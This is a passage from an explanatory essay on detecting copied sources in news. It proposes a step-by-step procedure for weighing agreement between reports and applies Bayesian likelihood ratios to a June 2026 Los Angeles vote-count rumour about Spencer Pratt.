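Careful liars can also get past it. In a simulation by Dong and colleagues, a thousand sources that copied everything from one liar couldn't overturn a single fact against 25 ordinary sources. But six liars were enough when the copiers took only half of their other entries from the first liar, because they then looked independent.

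Copying is harder to detect in news than in book listings, because a bookstore publishes hundreds of entries in a standard format, while two outlets may share few details that anyone can prove wrong. Berti-Equille and colleagues also warn that a political source may copy on only some subjects, and that similar opinions may reflect shared beliefs instead of copying.

The principle could still be useful, because outlets often keep a mistake when they reword a story. A developer could collect corrected errors, such as the Associated Press's false alert about the missile in Poland, and record which outlets repeated them. It would often not matter whether one outlet copied another or both relied on the same bad source, since their agreement would not be independent either way. Where the difference does matter, *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes later methods that look for several sources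 copying one, and for copies of copies.

### A procedure for one claim

No one seems to have tested a complete system for weighing agreement in the news. The following procedure is a synthesis of the research, not a tested system. To decide how confident to be in one claim, a model could:

1. Trace each report to its original source, using credits, links and publication times.
2. Merge reports that share an original source, but keep anything a reporter added, such as a call to city hall.
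3. Ask whom the claim helps, and whether each outlet or speaker wanted people to believe it.
4. Give extra weight to reports against interest, if the outlet or speaker probably demanded better evidence before making them.
5. Look for primary documents, such as court filings, full recordings or official results.
6. State the conclusion, the evidence for it and what remains unknown.

The first step needs a clear test of what counts as a separate source. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), which examines how language models check medical claims, provides a good example. It counts evidence as independent only if the evidence comes from a different study, trial or group of patients, so a second paper about the same trial doesn't qualify. For news, the equivalent would be a different witness, document or observation.

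Sometimes the original source is hidden, as when the Associated Press and Fox News each cited an unnamed official about the missile in Poland. The model can then use the shared-source formula. If the two reports are as likely as not to come from a single source, *c* is 0.5. With the numbers from the mayor example, their combined likelihood ratio is about 13 instead of 64, and a reader who began 10% confident in the claim should end up 59% confident instead of 88%.

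A separate program should probably carry out the first two steps and remove the copies before the model answers. Kawada and Kellis found that models often adopt answers they have correctly rejected in a separate check, so a model might identify two reports as copies and still count both.

### Applying it to the Los Angeles rumour

The June 2026 rumour that Spencer Pratt received none of about 24,000 votes in one update of the Los Angeles count shows how the steps fit together. A model that starts by giving the rumour a 10% probability might find the screenshot, along with the NBC News and Wikipedia pages that X's AI tool cited in its mistaken note. If the model treated these as three independent reports, each with the ratio of 8 from the mayor example, it would become 98% confident that the rumour was true.

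Tracing the figures shows that those in the screenshot and on the news sites came from the Associated Press' automated feed, and Wikipedia's probably did too. Counting the three as one report would bring the probability to 47%.

The screenshot dates from the minute before the feed loaded the part with Pratt's votes. During that minute, the feed would have shown no new votes for Pratt whether or not there were any. The screenshot therefore has a ratio of 1, and the probability returns to 10%.

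The next two steps concern the officials who denied the rumour. The rumour suited people who accused California's Democratic officials of fraud, so the Democratic governor's press office would want it dismissed. Bill Essayli, the federal prosecutor under President Trump, denied it against his own side's interest. In the hidden-donation example, a report from an eager source had a ratio of 2 and a report against interest had a ratio of 10. The press office's denial might therefore have a ratio of 2 and Essayli's a ratio of 10, both as evidence against the rumour.

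If the denials were independent, their combined ratio of 20 would lower the probability to about 0.6%. But the press office may have relied on the same county records that Essayli reviewed. Counting only Essayli's denial gives a probability of 1.1%.

The county's official results, the primary document, settle the matter because they show that Pratt received 21,870 votes in the update. If there were only one chance in a thousand of the results showing this when Pratt had received none, they would lower the probability that Pratt received none from 10% to about 0.01%. The model shouldn't also multiply by Essayli's ratio of 10, because Essayli was reading the same records. The review is still useful because it makes it less likely that county officials invented the figures without anyone noticing.

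The model could then answer that Pratt received 21,870 votes in the update, and that the zero appeared because the feed loaded in two parts. It should add that this evidence doesn't settle other complaints about the election. It shouldn't call the number of votes disputed just because raters on X never agreed on a correction.

A model asked during the sixty-second gap would have had only the incomplete feed. Its best answer would have been that the latest figures showed no new votes for Pratt, and that nobody had yet confirmed whether those figures were complete.
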